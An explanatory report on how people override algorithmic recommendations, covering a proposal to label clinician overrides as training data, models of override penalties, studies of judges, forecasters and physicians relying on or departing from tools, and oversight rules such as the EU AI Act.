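The software would choose a category based on the action taken, the clinician's past overrides and what other clinicians did with the same recommendation. If the screen also collected reason codes, the software would use those too. Singh and colleagues call such a code "a direct if noisy label". Reason codes would matter most when a system is new, because its developers would use them, along with hand-labelled examples, to set up the sorting software.

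Clinicians would respond with one or two clicks. Singh and colleagues estimate that each clinician would receive 400 to 600 recommendations a week. At ten seconds per recommendation, 500 would take about 83 minutes.

This limit suits some categories better than others. Developers need only the click for "workflow" overrides, since they will discard them anyway. When a clinician clicks "context", developers learn that the clinician had information the model lacked, but they can't add that information without knowing what it was. A short typed comment would be more useful than a code for these overrides, although Singh and colleagues think that systems that record overrides as unstructured text waste their best training data.

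Singh and colleagues developed the proposal while working on a single live system. They report no results, although they say validation is under way. The override rates they give, such as 15% among experienced internists and 80% among new nurse practitioners, are hypothetical.

### What wrong labels would teach the model

The proposal mainly addresses a problem that Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. If most clinicians refer patients to a cardiologist because they don't feel able to start the drug themselves, a simple training method will treat the drug as a poor recommendation, and the system will stop suggesting it. Avoiding this depends on the system identifying those overrides as capability overrides.

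Suppose the system recommends the drug 100 times. Clinicians accept 45 times and refer the patient to cardiology 55 times. In 15 of the referrals they think the drug is wrong for the patient, and in the other 40 they have never prescribed it and don't want to start it alone. For simplicity, assume training ignores the 40 capability overrides and counts every other response as one vote.

| Capability overrides wrongly labelled as judgement | Votes for the drug | Votes for referral | Share for the drug |
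|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| 20 of 40 | 45 | 35 | 56% |
| 30 of 40 | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| 40 of 40 | 45 | 55 | 45% |

With correct labels, the model learns a strong preference for the drug. If more than 30 of the 40 labels are wrong, it learns to prefer referral. Collecting more overrides would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

Clinicians have a motive to make this error, because "Not comfortable initiating" is awkward to record about oneself and "not appropriate for this patient" sounds better. The proposal strengthens this motive by including a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians lack skill in which areas. Reason codes can be unreliable even without such pressure, as "Inaccurate warning" sometimes was in the Boston intensive care units.

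The system could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a new nurse practitioner rejects the drug because the patient once had ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that these drugs can cause. If the software's only information is that she often rejects heart-failure drugs, it may attribute the override to inexperience and discard a correct warning.

As a safeguard against suppression bias, Singh and colleagues would also give more weight to clinicians whom the system rates as more skilled. A clinician's weight would be

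β = β₀ + β₁κ

where κ is her estimated skill, from 0 to 1, and the designers choose the other two numbers. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians have a skill of about 0.2 and override a good recommendation, while 15 skilled ones accept it. Take the skilled group's κ as 0.9. If β₀ and β₁ are both 0.5, the weights are 0.6 and 0.95. The weight enters the training formula twice, so what decides which option the model prefers is its square. That gives 35 × 0.36 = 12.6 for the overrides and 15 × 0.90 = 13.5 for the acceptances, and the good recommendation narrowly survives. With β₀ = 0.6 and β₁ = 0.4, the totals are 16.2 and 13.8, and it doesn't. The safeguard therefore works only if the designers favour skilled clinicians strongly enough.

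Giving experts' overrides extra weight has its own risk, since experts can share a mistake. The proposal's example of sound expert judgement is an internist who rejects an SGLT2 inhibitor because the patient's potassium is 5.6, which is high. High potassium is a good reason to withhold some other heart-failure drugs, but SGLT2 inhibitors don't usually raise it. If many internists had this habit, the model would learn it faster because of the extra weight.

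The system also estimates a clinician's skill partly by how well its own model predicts what they do, so a clinician who is right when the model is wrong may get a low rating. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity, which is one reason they want the check against outcomes. They also warn that a model can't learn from overrides of a recommendation it has stopped making, so they would have the system occasionally bring back recommendations it has dropped.

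### A reason for departing, none for following

Most systems that ask for a reason do so only when someone departs from the advice. In Allegheny County, workers needed approval if they decided not to investigate a family with the mandatory label, but not if they decided to investigate. The antibiotic prompt in Boston and Los Angeles also applied only to departures from the advice.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) shows mathematically how penalizing overrides can worsen decisions. In its model, the algorithm and the person each have information the other lacks, and the algorithm is designed to achieve the result the person wants. But the person suffers an additional penalty if she overrides the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's recommendation may face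 public anger if the defendant commits a crime.

Applied to the hotline, the penalty *D* changes the point at which a worker should investigate a labelled family from a / (a + m) to

a / (a + m + D)

With a = 1 and m = 4, the threshold is 20% without a penalty and 10% with a penalty of 5. Under the penalty, a worker who puts the risk at 15%, based on the score and what the caller told her, will order an investigation that she and the county would both consider unnecessary, so the caller's information makes no difference to her decision.

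A required note has a similar effect, although it burdens the worker every time she overrides, not only when she is wrong. If the burden of writing it is *d*, the threshold becomes (a − d) / (a + m). A note that bothers her half as much as a needless investigation would also lower the threshold to 10%.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the algorithm to compensate. It could less often make the recommendation that people are reluctant to override, or make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain.

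A hospital that collects reasons only for overrides also can't tell a doctor who followed the advice after checking the chart from one who follows all advice. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, which makes her acceptances almost useless as training data. If only overrides required reasons, an auditor looking for careless decisions would find plenty of text about overrides but none about her acceptances.

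The case for such rules is that people often override good advice for bad reasons. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a forecasting textbook chapter, recommends documenting and justifying any change to a statistical forecast, because this makes overriding harder and guards against unnecessary changes. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer. Merchants seemed to have knowledge that the machine lacked about products with little sales history, but on average, letting them override its forecasts did harm.

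A one-sided rule helps if it prevents more bad overrides than good ones. Suppose people override 80% of a model's wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones, and requiring a reason halves both rates. If the model is right 90 times in 100, the rule prevents 4 good overrides and 4.5 bad ones, so it helps slightly. It prevents 8 good overrides and only 4 bad ones if the model is right 80 times in 100. The rule would do better if people found bad overrides harder to justify than good ones, as its supporters expect.

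Paul Goodwin's experiment in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) supports the textbook's advice. Goodwin tested three ways to stop people from making needless changes to statistical forecasts. Requiring a recorded reason for each change led people to use the forecasts better and improved accuracy. But so did making the statistical forecast the default and requiring an explicit request to change it, so the benefit may have come from the extra step rather than from having to think of a reason. The result also doesn't show what would happen with a model that makes serious errors, or if people had to give a reason for following the model too.

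Judges often override predictive tools, and the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, and seeing it did not significantly change their error rate. The review found no sign that judges rely too much on such tools, and one study it covers found that the tools' influence weakened over time. These results count against the fear that people will simply comply, at least in courts where judges feel free to disagree.

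Researchers still know little about why judges override algorithms. One study of 62 judges found that some made better decisions than the algorithm. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although having one did little to predict misconduct. A written reason could expose such a mistake if the judge mentioned the address, but judges may not report what influenced them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

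### Physicians who followed a wrong classification

A rule that requires doctors to explain only their overrides doesn't cover cases where they follow bad advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. In the study, physicians decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since patients in both groups were equally likely to recover.

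| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of the drug's effectiveness (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

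In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "less sensitive" ones, and could expect about 70% of each group to recover. The physicians still rated the drug as more effective in the highly sensitive patients. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated, and most of them would have recovered without the drug, yet the physicians thought it worked.

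Vinas and colleagues did not ask physicians for reasons. In their first experiment, the right decision was to treat every patient. If a rule had required reasons only for overrides, physicians who treated a patient labeled "less sensitive" would have had to justify it, while those who followed the label and withheld the drug would not.

The task was artificial in ways that probably encouraged trust in the AI. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the patients beyond the label and the outcomes, and nobody told them that the AI might be unreliable. Relying on the label may have been reasonable at first, but these conditions are a weaker excuse for their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

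Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which experienced primary care physicians resisted incorrect AI advice better than medical students did. One of the researchers explained that an expert can check the AI's explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence. The hotline staff in Allegheny County were in the expert's position because they had the call, the original records and years of practice without the tool.

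### What oversight rules ask people to record

Governments have long relied on human overrides as a safeguard, with little evidence that they work. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people usually override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, and treated the Allegheny study as an exception. Some agencies already required written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, but Green noted that researchers still had to evaluate both measures.

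The survey also reveals a conflict between data-protection guidance and requiring a written reason for every override. European data-protection authorities and the UK's Information Commissioner warned that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An organisation that follows this guidance wants its staff to override regularly to show that their oversight is real, but requiring a written reason each time discourages them from overriding.

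Legal requirements for what people must write down have changed little, at least in the EU. Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 12 requires such systems to log events automatically. Neither article requires a person to record a reason for overriding the system or for following it. In interviews from 2024 that Mingels (2026) reanalysed, Dutch clinicians said they had limited legal and organisational support for responding to errors when they use AI. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).
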